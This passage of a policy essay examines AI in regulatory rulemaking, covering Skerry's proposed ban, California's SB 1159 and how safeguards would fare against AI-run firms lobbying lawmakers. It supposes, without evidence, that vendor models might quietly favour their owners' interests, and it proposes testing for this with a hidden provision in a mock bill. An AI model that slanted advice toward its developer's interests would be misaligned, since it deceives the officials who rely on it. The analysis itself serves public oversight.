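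Skerry thinks agencies shouldn't use AI in rulemaking at all. She argues that AI makes things up, may rely on junk science from outside the official record, and can't make the value judgements that rules require. She also thinks checking its work properly would probably take longer than having experts do the work from the start. If agencies do use AI, she wants them to disclose it, test the systems and have people verify the results.

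Skerry's comparison of AI to the predictive text on a phone is dated, because AI systems can already carry out long, skilled tasks. Her warning that agencies risk "model collapse" if they feed AI-written comments into their models misapplies the term, which refers to models getting worse when developers train them on other models' output. A model can summarise comments without being trained on them. Her point about value judgements is stronger. A model can estimate how many fires a ten-day deadline would prevent, but officials, who are accountable to the public, still have to decide how much cost that justifies.

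John Nay and Troy Paredes make the opposing case in *How Regulators Can Use AI* (2025), which Skerry's memo summarises. They argue that AI could compare more variables than people can when estimating a rule's effects, and could later check whether the rule worked. Nay's company sells legal AI, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, has suggested more modest uses whose results people can easily check, such as finding outdated rules and incorrect cross-references.

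The main problem with Skerry's ban is that it would bind only agencies. Companies would keep using AI to write comments, and officials would have to read them without it. But if the manufacturer's AI wrote 3,000 pages and the agency's AI wrote the replies, it's possible that no human would have considered the objections. Skerry cites an argument that courts may require agencies to explain how they instructed an AI system and how staff checked its answers. Agencies could then use AI to read comments, but letting it make the decision would be risky.

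Agencies also have to buy these systems from companies that may have a stake in the rules. Alphabet owns both Google and Waymo, whose driverless cars the Department of Transportation regulates. There's no evidence that Google's Gemini favours Waymo, but an official who relied on it for a rule on driverless cars would have no simple way to tell. Officials could put the same question to models from several suppliers, but that works less well for laws on AI, where the suppliers may all want the same thing. A legislature could test for this bias by hiding a provision that favours AI developers in a mock bill and seeing which models point it out.

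### What the proposed changes would cost

California has gone furthest in addressing AI in its rules on public participation. The Assembly passed SB 1159 by 74 to 0 and the Senate by 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment on rules, speak at public meetings or request records under several state laws. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a human took part.

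This would do little to restrain an AI-run firm, because the law still counts corporations as persons, so the company could submit the comment in its own name. The ban on fake participants is more useful, but it doesn't cover fakes that people write by hand, and the word "knowingly" could protect companies that avoid asking questions. The section containing the ban also sets no penalty.

The law lets people use AI for their own comments and requests, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". A reporter who used AI to send the same records request to all 58 California counties might exceed that. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed the bill, warned that it could discourage this kind of research and that an agency could dismiss a real person as a machine. The detection tools the law mentions are for sound, images and video, according to the Assembly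 committee's analysis, so they wouldn't show whether AI wrote a letter. Officials might judge by style instead, which would be hardest on people who use AI because they have a disability or struggle to write in English.

Another option is to require a named person to answer for each submission. That would give investigators someone to question and make fake submissions riskier. But a battery factory worker might not report a fire hazard if her employer could see her name. Oakland Privacy also points out that people can now comment at local meetings under an alias. Agencies could require names only from organisations, or check a name without publishing it. An AI-run firm could still pay someone to sign whatever it wrote, so the signer would need real authority to stop a submission and some liability for false statements.

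A record of who asked for a text and who paid for it would be more useful than a record of who or what wrote it. Honest people would disclose that AI had helped them, and officials might take their letters less seriously, while dishonest companies would disclose nothing. So many people now use AI to write that the disclosure wouldn't distinguish a lobbying campaign from a tenant's complaint. A legislator considering the ninety-day deadline needs to know that it came from the manufacturer, and it hardly matters whether a lawyer or a program wrote it.

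Legislators could also limit political activity by AI-run firms directly, for example by barring them from funding campaigns or proposing amendments. They would first have to define such a firm, and a company could escape the definition by having a manager approve every decision without reading it. American courts strongly protect companies' political speech, so they might strike down a ban. A ban could also stop a shopkeeper whose business runs on AI from objecting to a rule on the shop's behalf, though she could still object as an individual.

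### Which safeguards would hold?

These judgements are inferences, since no AI-run firm is known to have tried to influence a law.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Against an AI-run firm |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on officials' later jobs | Officials who care about their careers | Holds |
| Consumer advocates | Secure funding and access to company records | Holds, if access includes AI logs |
| Single-subject rules | The contents of the bill | Holds as well as it does now |
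| Legislative and agency experts | Outside text arriving slowly enough for people to check | Needs changing: AI tools that staff can test and replace |
| Duty to answer comments | Writing being expensive | Needs changing: sorting by argument and length limits for companies |
| Penalties for fraud | Somebody who knew and fears punishment | Needs changing: companies answer for what their AI knew |
| Lobbying registers based on working hours | Human lobbyists and visible spending | Fails |
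| Counting comments to measure public opinion | Known identities | Fails |
| Spotting campaigns by identical wording | Variety being expensive | Fails |
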